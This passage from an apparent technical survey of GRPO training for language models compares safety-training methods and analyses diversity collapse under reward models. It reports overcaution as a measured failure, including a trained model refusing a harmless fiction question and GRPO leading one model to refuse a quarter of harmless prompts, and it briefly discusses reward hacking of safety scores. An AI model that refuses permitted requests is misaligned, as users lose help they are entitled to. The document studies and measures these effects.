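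Three Qwen2.5 models were then trained using GRPO on the combined score, with four answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The 7,000 prompts, 6,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, were all attempts to elicit bad behavior.

| Model size | Safety, before | Safety, after | Meaningfulness, before | Meaningfulness, after | Average of four, before | Average of four, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
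| 0.5 billion | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 14 billion | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

(The averages here are recalculated from the four scores, because the published ones for the smallest model don't match them.)

These scores came from the same reward model used for training, so they show only that GRPO raised the proxy score. A blind human comparison provides better evidence. Three annotators compared the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 prompts before and after training, and they preferred the trained model in 72 percent of cases and the original in 10 percent. That lead is too large to be chance, but the prompts were all adversarial, so the comparison doesn't measure whether the model refuses ordinary requests more often.

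One example in Li and colleagues' paper suggests that training for harmlessness might cause needless refusals. When asked how a fictional secret agent could get past facial recognition, the original model described known weaknesses in general terms, along with countermeasures. The trained model refused and offered to discuss general security principles. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement, but some readers would call it a needless refusal.

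Li and colleagues also trained the smallest policy with a reward model that predicted only the combined score. Safety reached 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 from the four-aspect version, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.04, and the model refused somewhat more often than necessary. They conclude that predicting the aspects separately keeps safety from dominating.

The mathematics doesn't support that explanation, because GRPO receives a single number either way and both reward models estimate the same equally weighted combination of ratings. If both predicted their targets perfectly, the rewards would be identical. Learning four aspects may have made the network more accurate, but differences this small could also come from variation between training runs.

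### GRPO as a baseline in ThinkSafe

GRPO can reinforce a safe answer only if the policy samples one. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) obtains safe answers by telling the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then recording its reasoning and refusal. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, removes any unsafe responses. Ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the remaining responses without the instruction. The training data also includes the model's own answers to harmless prompts.

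Most of these models could recognize harm when told to look for it. Even the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, produced refusals that passed the filter on 95 percent of harmful prompts. To test filtering without the instruction, Lee and colleagues sampled five ordinary answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe, which favors prompts the model already handles. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these data had an average safety error of 21.3 percent, slightly worse than the 19.6 percent before training. With the instruction, the error fell to 4.5 percent.

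Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO only on the smallest model. GRPO's reward combined a format check with the probability that Llama-Guard-3 assigned to "safe." The safety error in the table averages the share of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the share of refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

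| Method | Safety error | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 48.2% | 44.9% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.6% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |

GRPO improved safety without hurting reasoning, but it took about seven times as long as ThinkSafe and achieved less. Llama-Guard-3 also judged the three harm benchmarks, so GRPO was optimizing nearly the same score that the tests used. Its weaker result therefore looks more like a failure to raise the score than reward hacking.

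The comparison has limits. The GRPO run took its optimizer settings and batch size from the fine-tuning experiments, and nothing suggests that Lee and colleagues tuned them for reinforcement learning. GRPO's safety reward also gave a refusal full credit even when the prompt was harmless. Because the average combines two kinds of error, we can't tell without a separate XSTest result whether the model learned to refuse harmless prompts.

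### Adding safe references to GRPO

Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, builds ThinkSafe's safe answers into GRPO. For each harmful prompt, it adds a term that raises the probability of a prewritten safe response, including its reasoning. This term still trains the model toward safety when all the sampled answers are unsafe. Beacon also drops the two middle-ranked answers from each group of eight, so that the update concentrates on the larger differences.

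Harmful and harmless prompts get different rewards. ArmoRM, the strong reward model from earlier experiments, scores each answer for safety, utility and honesty. On harmful prompts, only safety counts. On harmless ones, the reward is

min( safety, average of safety, utility and honesty )

Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.8 for honesty, and a helpful answer scores 0.8 on all three. A reward based on safety alone would favor the refusal, but this reward gives the refusal 0.6 and the helpful answer 0.8. On harmless prompts, Beacon also adds an extra KL penalty to keep the policy close to its original behavior.

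The table shows two of the four models in the main comparison. The DeepSeek model is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. "Harmful" is the average share of harmful answers on three benchmarks, and "refused" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Method | Harmful, Qwen3 8B | Refused, Qwen3 8B | Reasoning, Qwen3 8B | Harmful, DeepSeek 8B | Refused, DeepSeek 8B | Reasoning, DeepSeek 8B |
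|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| GRPO | 20.0% | 2.0% | 78.1% | 13.0% | 25.6% | 63.3% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Beacon | 2.1% | 1.2% | 80.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 67.9% |

Plain GRPO barely improved Qwen3's safety, and on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it raised the share of harmful answers from 29.8 to 33.0 percent. It made the DeepSeek model much safer but also led it to refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts. Beacon did well on all three measures, although the DeepSeek model still gave harmful answers to 21 percent of the prompts in the HarmBench benchmark, slightly more than with GRPO.

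The baseline may have been weak because Chen and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty in the GRPO objective to 1, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. A penalty that strong could keep a policy close to its unsafe starting point.

It is also unclear how often advantages vanish with ArmoRM's continuous scores. Chen and colleagues count an unsafe group as collapsed if no advantage exceeds 0.05 in absolute value. But GRPO's advantages are that small only when the group's scores are nearly tied. Ties are common with the 0-or-1 reward in their preliminary study. With ArmoRM, they would arise mainly when every answer in a group fails the format check and gets zero.

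On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average safety error, which includes refusals on XSTest, was 15.5 percent for GRPO and 1.9 percent for Beacon. Beacon's error rose to 4.7 percent without the safe references and to 5.4 percent when it kept the middle answers. The references therefore account for only a small part of Beacon's lead over GRPO. Normalizing the rewards separately, as GDPO does, left the error at 16.1 percent.

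Treating harmless prompts separately had a clearer purpose and effect. Refusals on XSTest were 14.4 percent with neither the separate rewards nor the extra KL penalty, 7.8 percent with only the penalty, 6.6 percent with only the rewards, and 1.2 percent with both. The version with 14.4 percent refusals has a reported average error of 2.4 percent over four benchmarks, but the refusals alone would add 3.6 points to that average, so at least one of these two figures must be wrong.

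Sun and colleagues protect reasoning by changing the gradient. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r that of the reasoning loss. When the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

new g_s = g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] · g_r

For a small enough step, the safety update then can't reduce the reasoning reward. This guarantee covers only the reasoning problems in the batch, so training still needs harmless prompts and a reward for answering them to prevent needless refusals.

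### Rule-governed rewards for models that read images

A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can form a dangerous request together. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, train models to check for this with a reward based on rules. GPT-5 labeled the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe for about 3,000 examples, and the researchers discarded uncertain cases. The model must label all three before it answers. Its reward is

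format check × ( 0.5 · label score + 0.5 · behavior score )

The label score is zero if the model mislabels the combination. Otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 each for labeling the image and the text correctly. The behavior score is 1 if the model labels the combination correctly and then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. A search for words such as "sorry" and "cannot" detects refusals.

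A needless refusal therefore earns at most half of the maximum reward. The reward has only seven possible values, so answers that differ only in style usually tie. But the word search could count a helpful answer containing "cannot" as a refusal. On a safe request, any answer without refusal words also gets the full behavior score, even if the answer is poor.

Rong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o-mini to rate the models' safety, with scores rescaled to 100, and to judge refusals of harmless requests.

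| Measure | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks | 90.6 | 99.2 | 89.3 | 99.0 |
| Recognizing risky combinations | 89.9 | 93.9 | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 27.0% | 24.3% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| General ability | 76.3 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.8 |

The models became safer without refusing more often or losing general ability. Fine-tuning on an existing safety dataset instead made both models refuse at least 95 percent of the harmless requests. Rewarding only the labels or only the behavior gave lower safety scores than rewarding both. Rong and colleagues didn't train the same models with GRPO and a learned safety score, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from using rules.

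### What supplied the scores

Safety classifiers are also trained networks, but they learn from labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" rather than from preferences. The table compares the sources of the training rewards with the judges used for testing.

| Study | Reward on harmful prompts | Reward on harmless prompts | Judge of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Learned ratings of four aspects | No harmless prompts | Same reward model, plus three annotators |
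| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Classifier, with or without a learned helpfulness score | No harmless prompts | Another classifier and a language model |
| Kim and colleagues | Moderation classifier | Learned preference score | HarmBench's own classifier |
| Lee and colleagues, GRPO run | Classifier's probability of "safe" | Same | Same classifier |
| Rong and colleagues | Rules and GPT-5's labels | Same | GPT-4o-mini |
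| Chen and colleagues | ArmoRM's safety score | Three ArmoRM scores | Llama-Guard-3, GPT-6 and people |

Chen and colleagues offer the best test of a learned safety score, because Llama-Guard-3's ratings of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model closely matched those of GPT-6 and human annotators. UARM's predictions on PKU-SafeRLHF were accurate but have not been tested this way.

Several studies used test prompts from outside the training set. Kim and colleagues trained on ambiguous prompts from another source and measured refusals on XSTest. They tested safety with attacks that search for prompts to break a particular model. Chen and colleagues ran four such attacks on 300 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 1.3 percent of the time against Beacon, 6.6 percent against ThinkSafe and 11.8 percent against GRPO. Li and colleagues took their training and test prompts from the same collection.

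Test prompts that are new to the policy may have appeared in the reward model's training data. Chen and colleagues don't compare their test prompts with ArmoRM's training data, and none of these studies reports how accurately the reward model scores the trained policy's answers to unfamiliar attacks. A low attack success rate shows that the final policy resists the tested attacks, but further training could still exploit errors in the safety score that those attacks didn't reveal.

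## Why answers to open-ended prompts become alike

A language model asked ten times for a short poem about the sea could write ten different poems or nearly the same poem each time. Training on a reward model's scores tends to make its answers more alike, which is known as diversity collapse. As earlier sections noted, the answers in a GRPO group then get similar scores. Diversity collapse is also a problem for users who want several ideas to choose from.

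### Measuring variety

The most direct measure counts the distinct answers a model gives to one prompt. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended prompts, uses a classifier trained on human judgments to group answers that serve the same purpose for a user. With ten samples, the number of groups ranges from 1 to 10.

Embedding distance turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distance over all pairs. Entropy uses the probabilities p of the possible answers or kinds of answer:

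entropy = −Σ p · log p

Raising e to the entropy of the answer distribution gives an effective number of answers. This number is 2 when two answers are equally likely and 1.44 when one of the two has a probability of 88 percent.

Different measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 at successive stages of its training. On story prompts, the final reasoning model's wording was more varied than the base model's, with a score of 0.80 against 0.23, but its stories were more similar, with an embedding distance of 0.20 against 0.54. In *REI* (2026), which used GRPO to train a model to propose research ideas, the entropy over families of methods fell steadily, and less varied wording did not explain the fall.

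All of these measures concern variety among answers to one prompt, which is separate from variety across prompts. A model might write ten different poems about the sea, yet use the same ten plots and rhyme schemes for every other subject. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training reduced both kinds of variety. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, but all prompts share the model's parameters, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model was trained on mathematics with a verifier, its answers became less varied even on questions it had not solved.

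### How a small preference becomes a dominant answer

Suppose training maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

with the probabilities π(y) adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

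r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

The constant of proportionality cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.05 the higher-scoring answer ends up e² times as likely as the other, or about 7 times.

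With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the odds that an annotator prefers the first answer are exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). Training raises those odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the policy would produce the two answers in the same proportion as annotators choose them, but developers use much smaller values of β.

| Score gap | Annotators preferring the higher-scoring answer | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.05 | Odds at β = 0.001 |
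|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 1.01 | 1.2 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 | 7.4 | about 10⁴³ |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 | 22,000 | about 10²¹⁷ |

Because a reward model's scores almost never tie, its small preferences, including its errors, decide which of two equally good answers survives.

The loss of diversity can be large when many answers are equally good. Suppose they start out equally likely and their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Training then lowers the entropy by about σ²/(2β²). With σ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that is 2 nats, so the effective number of answers falls from 1,000 to about 135. With the same β and σ = 0.3, the error size used in earlier examples, the formula gives 18 nats, but 1,000 equally likely answers have only 6.9 nats of entropy. The approximation no longer holds, and a handful of answers take most of the probability.

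### When the objective itself has a narrow solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from the odds formula that even a perfectly executed training run should often produce collapse, so better optimization or more computing power wouldn't prevent it. The paper calls a solution "multimodal" if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and identifies two common conditions under which it isn't.

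The optimal policy under a KL penalty can concentrate on a few answers under two conditions. The first is a weak penalty combined with scores that differ, as they usually do with a reward model. The second applies at any penalty strength β. If two answers have equal rewards, as two correct answers do under a verifier, the exponential of their reward difference divided by β equals 1. Their odds therefore stay the same as in the reference model, and a correct answer that was ten times rarer than another remains ten times rarer.

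The word "collapse" fits the first condition better than the second, because when rewards are equal, the formula preserves any imbalance in the reference model but doesn't add to it.

The title is also broader than the result, because some values of β do give multimodal solutions. Two answers end up equally likely when

β = (difference in score) / (difference in reference log-probability)

with the higher-scoring answer being the rarer one. In one simulation, the common answer scored 0.75 and the rare one 1, and their reference log-probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The formula puts the balance at 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The simulated policy did switch from favoring the common answer at β = 0.15 to favoring the rare one at β = 0.10. But one β can't balance every pair of good answers on every prompt.

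*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same solution. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. Both results are correct, but they rest on different definitions of collapse. Under this paper's definition, a model has not collapsed even if an answer's odds fall to 1 to 10⁴³, although no user will ever see that answer.

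Training implicitly minimizes the divergence from the policy to the target distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the policy concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue against this kind of explanation in general. They say that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target whichever direction of the divergence it minimizes, so the target's shape matters most. Real runs stop before reaching the target, so the direction of the divergence and the shape of the target could both contribute.

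The exponential formula doesn't describe GRPO exactly, because GRPO's KL estimator in effect penalizes the divergence from the reference model to the policy. For that penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues derive

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two equally likely answers with a gap of 0.1, this gives odds of 4.2 to 1 at β = 0.05 and 200 to 1 at β = 0.001. The second figure is far below 10⁴³ but still leaves the lower-scoring answer with only half a percent. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also weakens the penalty on closely scored answers, which pushes the odds back up.

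Many runs use no KL penalty. According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, developers of reasoning models often dropped it to help the model learn. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, and only the length of training limits the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in an idealized model of training, the odds of a higher-reward answer over a lower-reward one grow exponentially with training time, at a rate proportional to the difference in reward.

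### Before and after in language models

The clearest measurements on text come from *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 real user prompts, using a Skywork reward model and no KL penalty. They subtracted the group mean from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. After training, they sampled ten answers to each of 400 NoveltyBench prompts.

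| | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| After training, groups of two | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| After training, groups of eight | 3.51 | 9.07 |

The figures average three training runs. The reward also included a bonus for variety, but in groups of two, both answers get the same bonus, so subtracting the group mean cancels it and those runs effectively rewarded only quality. In groups of eight, part of the bonus remains, which may explain the smaller loss of variety. When Gao and colleagues asked a model trained in groups of two for a random prime between 1 and 50, it answered 23 in seven of ten samples.

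Li and colleagues measured an even larger drop in a Llama model. But GX-Chen and colleagues found little change when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and another Skywork reward model. Distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error, while the reward-model score rose from 10.94 to 14.80. Embedding distance fell from 0.220 to 0.193, a drop of about twice the standard error of the difference. The loss of diversity can therefore be small even when the proxy score improves considerably. The experiments used different models, training lengths and learning rates, so they can't show why the loss was mild in one case and severe in the others.

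### The same faces in generated images

Collapse is easier to see in images. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with GRPO and learned preference scores. Given a prompt for a photo of a cute young woman, the baseline model produced images with nearly identical expressions and camera angles. They trained this baseline without the KL penalty because the penalty slowed the improvement in quality.

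They measured variety with DreamSim, a model of how different two pictures look to people. After training the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, against two different reward models, they got these results:

| Reward model | Perceptual distance between images | Deviation from the original model's images |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.128 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 0.163 | 34.0 |

The images were 27 percent more varied under HPSv3. Liu and colleagues don't report the untrained generator's variety in this comparison, so readers can't calculate from the table how much variety was lost under either reward model.

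In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Liu, He and Li (2026) attribute what they call preference mode collapse to the biases of reward models, which score certain styles, compositions and colors higher. One remedy they describe, D²-Align, looks for a direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds to such a bias and removes it. They report that this considerably reduced the collapse. They also report that existing generators, when prompted for several people in one picture, produced faces so similar that they scored below 50 percent on a test of unique faces.

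### Reward model, optimizer or earlier training

The *DiverseGRPO* comparison is evidence that what the reward model scores highly affects how alike the outputs become, because the generator and the optimizer stayed the same and GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores. But the model trained with PickScore had moved further from its original images, so it may have been at a later stage of the same process. Comparing the models at equal distance from the original model would separate the two explanations. D²-Align provides more direct evidence because it deliberately changes the reward model's bias.

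The optimizer can narrow a policy even when the reward doesn't favor any answer. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave both numbers the same reward. According to their formula, training should have preserved the reference model's odds at every β. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs, over a range of β values, ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually the one the model had favored at the start.

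One likely reason is that ordinary gradient steps favor common answers. If a policy stores a separate logit (an unnormalized log-probability) for each answer, the expected gradient for that logit is

π(y) · ( r(y) − m )

where m is the expected score. Suppose both numbers earn 1 point, badly formatted replies earn nothing, and the model writes "1" three times as often as "2." The logit of "1" then rises three times as fast. The KL penalty should eventually restore the original odds, but a weak penalty does so slowly. Chance differences in what the policy happens to sample could add to the drift.

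GRPO's division by the standard deviation seems to matter less here. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, the model trained with RLOO, which omits this division, gave 3.88 distinct answers with an embedding distance of 0.192, almost the same as with GRPO. This is only one comparison, and neither method lost much variety in it.

Much of a released model's loss of variety may occur before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on 15 tasks at each stage of Olmo 3's training: fine-tuning on example answers, DPO, and a version of GRPO with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

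| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from the answers of only two other models, which probably explains its steep early loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made it answer without reasoning first, the lost variety did not return. The RL-Zero result shows that group-relative training doesn't always cause a severe collapse. But the Olmo experiments did not use a preference reward model, so they can't show how much variety such a reward model would have removed at the last stage.

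Unbalanced training data is another possible cause. In *REI*, rebalancing the examples across families of methods left the collapse largely unchanged.

### When narrowing is an improvement

Training is meant to remove some variety. A base model's ten answers may differ because three are off topic and two contradict themselves, and that kind of variety doesn't help a user. The Olmo models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept almost all of the base model's variety on story prompts, but an automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The Think and Instruct models lost 63 percent of the variety, measured by embedding distance, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

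Training can reduce variety by removing wrong answers or by making correct answers more alike. Where a verifier exists, researchers can separate these effects by measuring variety among all answers and then among only the correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues did this on six tasks. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for 83 percent of the total loss of variety on the instruction-following test IFEval, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on one programming benchmark and less than 10 percent on another. The rest came from removing wrong answers.

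Open-ended prompts have no such check, but an evaluator can still set a minimum quality, using human ratings or a reward model not used in training, and measure variety among the answers that pass. If the policy produces fewer kinds of passing answers than it did before training, then training has removed some that were worth keeping.

NoveltyBench combines quality and variety in one number, called utility. It goes through the ten answers in order and gives each one its quality score if it is new, or zero if it repeats an earlier one. As *String Seed of Thought* (2025) explains, each later answer counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, on the assumption that users lose patience. Utility is the weighted average of these ten scores. Ten copies of an answer rated 9 have a utility of 2.0. Four different answers rated 7, followed by six repeats, have a utility of 4.6.

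In Gao and colleagues' experiment, utility fell from 4.01 to 3.44 with groups of two, even though the average first answer was much better. With groups of eight, utility rose slightly, to 4.12, because the gain in quality outweighed a smaller loss of variety. The balance between quality and variety depends on the factor of 0.8, and someone who reads only the first answer would prefer either trained model to the original.

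Utility also relies on a learned quality score, which in this experiment came from the same family of reward models as the training reward. Gao and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5.5 group and score the answers to 100 of the prompts. By its ratings, neither GRPO model beat the untrained model on both utility and the number of distinct answers.

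## Rewarding variety within the group

An obvious remedy for diversity collapse is a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. Let q₁ and q₂ be the reward model's scores, d the distance between the two answers and λ the weight of the bonus. Then

r₁ = q₁ + λd and r₂ = q₂ + λd

A₁ = r₁ − (r₁ + r₂)/2 = (q₁ − q₂)/2

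The distance cancels out, so two different poems with equal scores both get an advantage of zero, as do two copies of one poem, whatever the value of λ.

### Why larger groups keep less than half of the bonus

Suppose a group of four contains three versions of one joke, each with a quality of 1, and a different joke with a quality of 0.8. Each answer receives a bonus of 0.2 times the share of the other answers that differ from it.

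| | Quality | Bonus | Reward | Dr. GRPO advantage | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each version of the common joke | 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.07 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| The different joke | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.05 | +0.20 |

The rewards add up to 4.2, compared with 4.0 if the fourth joke had been another copy, so the different joke improves the group by the trainer's measure. Dr. GRPO still suppresses it. It also gives each of the other jokes a bonus, which raises the mean that the trainer subtracts from the different joke's reward.

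Gao and colleagues, whose training runs supplied the clearest measurements of collapse in text, derive the general rule in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Subtracting the group mean is harmless when each reward depends on one answer alone. With a variety bonus, an answer also affects the rewards of the others. Let own(y) be the reward that answer y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total that the other answers can expect when y is in the group. The average update then favors answers with a high value of

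own(y) + α · ext(y)

Maximizing the group's average reward requires α = 1. Subtracting the group mean makes α equal to −1/(G − 1), so GRPO penalizes an answer for raising the others' rewards.

For a distance bonus, the two parts are equally large, apart from a constant. The correct weight on the bonus is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, and GRPO's weight is 1 − 1/(G − 1). The share that GRPO keeps is

(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

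which is zero for groups of two, a third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight. It never reaches one half. When the bonus is simply added to quality, a trainer can compensate by raising λ, which means tripling it for groups of four. In groups of two, no value of λ helps.

### Team-GRPO

The estimator that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for what it adds to the group:

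Aᵢ = R − G/(G − 1) · R₋ᵢ

R is the group's total reward, and R₋ᵢ is the total after the trainer removes answer i and recalculates the bonuses. Removing the different joke leaves three copies with a total of 3.0, so the joke's advantage is 4.2 − (4/3) · 3.0 = 0.2. R₋ᵢ doesn't depend on answer i, so subtracting it doesn't bias the update. The calculation reuses distances the trainer already has, but if a judge rates the whole group at once, Team-GRPO needs G extra calls to the judge.

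Removing an answer from a group of two leaves one answer with nothing to compare it to. For groups of two, Team-GRPO uses r₁ + r₂ − b, where b is an estimate of the expected total based on the other answer's quality and batch averages. Two different good answers can both get positive advantages, and two copies can both get negative ones. However, subtracting b removes only part of a reward model's offset for the prompt, while subtracting the group mean removes all of it.

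Gao and colleagues tested the theory on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that chose among four options. The reward was the chosen option's quality (1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0) plus a bonus for differing. The best policy for the group's reward gives the top option 54 percent of the probability. GRPO without the standard deviation gave it 100 percent in groups of two, 88 percent in groups of four and 80 percent in groups of eight, all within a percentage point of the theory's predictions. Team-GRPO came within a point of 54 percent at every group size.

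Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't restore the bonus. In groups of two, it leaves only the sign of the quality difference, so the policy still learns nothing about variety. In larger groups, the effect is inconsistent. The top option's share fell to 70 percent in groups of four and 72 percent in groups of eight, closer to the best policy than without the division. But when the same model was trained with groups of four to reproduce the spread of national survey answers, the division raised its squared error from 0.181 to 0.207. Team-GRPO's error was 0.074.

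### NoveltyBench results

For open-ended prompts, Gao and colleagues used the reward q(1 + λD), where q is the reward model's score converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and D is the average embedding distance from the other answers. In a group of two, GRPO's advantage is then

A₁ = ½ · (q₁ − q₂) · (1 + λd)

Distance only magnifies the difference in quality, so a larger λ favors the higher-scoring answer most strongly in pairs whose answers differ most. The table adds Team-GRPO to the earlier GRPO results, with λ = 2 and three runs per method.

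| | Utility | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of two | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of eight | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO's answers were slightly more varied than the untrained model's, and it reached the highest utility. But its single-answer quality was 0.53 points lower than GRPO's in groups of two and 0.37 points lower in groups of eight.

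Some of the gap in groups of two arises because the value of λ suits GRPO poorly. With λ = 1, GRPO's utility rose to 3.83 and its number of distinct answers to 3.19, but both were still below the untrained model's. GRPO's policy also moved more than twice as far from the starting model as Team-GRPO's. At equal KL divergence, Team-GRPO's lead in utility shrank from about 1.2 to 0.84. In Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings, Team-GRPO beat the untrained model on both utility and distinct answers, unlike GRPO.

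These gains are unlikely to come from exploiting the distance measure, because NoveltyBench uses a separate classifier to count distinct answers. The answers also look different. When asked for the single best icebreaker question, the GRPO model asked what the listener was passionate about in eight of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave seven distinct questions in ten samples.

### Why multiply quality by variety

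Adding a distinctness score to a quality score can reward an answer just for being different from the rest. For example, in a group of eight, six answers might say the same thing well, one might be good and different, and one might be off topic. If an answer's distinctness is the share of the other seven that differ from it, the off-topic answer gets the same distinctness score as the good, different one.

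| | Quality | Distinctness | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Product | Advantage from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each common answer | 0.8 | 0.29 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Different and good | 0.7 | 1 | 1.70 | +0.52 | 0.70 | +0.42 |
| Off topic | 0.2 | 1 | 1.20 | +0.02 | 0.20 | −0.08 |

If the reward is the sum of quality and distinctness, the policy learns to go off topic more often. Multiplying them instead gives the off-topic answer the lowest reward, because its poor quality keeps the product low even though it is fully distinct. A smaller weight on distinctness in the sum would also fix the problem in this example, but the right weight depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

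Multiplying quality by distinctness protects less against rewarding off-topic answers as the other answers become more alike. If seven answers agree and the eighth is off topic, each of the seven has a distinctness of one seventh and a product of 0.11, below the off-topic answer's 0.20. The form q(1 + λD) is safer here because a duplicate keeps full credit for its quality. With λ = 2, the seven common answers each get 1.03 and the off-topic one gets 0.60.

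### DARLING

DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), from Li and colleagues, multiplies each answer's reward model score by its distinctness, the fraction of the other answers in the group that are not equivalent to it. A classifier like NoveltyBench's determines whether two answers are equivalent. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun on "bug," those two each have a distinctness of 2/3 and the other two have 1. The trainer then subtracts the group mean from each product, without dividing by the standard deviation.

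Li and colleagues trained Llama models with groups of eight answers per prompt. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4o rates a model's answers above reference answers, with a correction for length.

| | AlpacaEval, 8B | Distinct answers, 8B | AlpacaEval, 70B | Distinct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 | – | – |
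| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 | – | – |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

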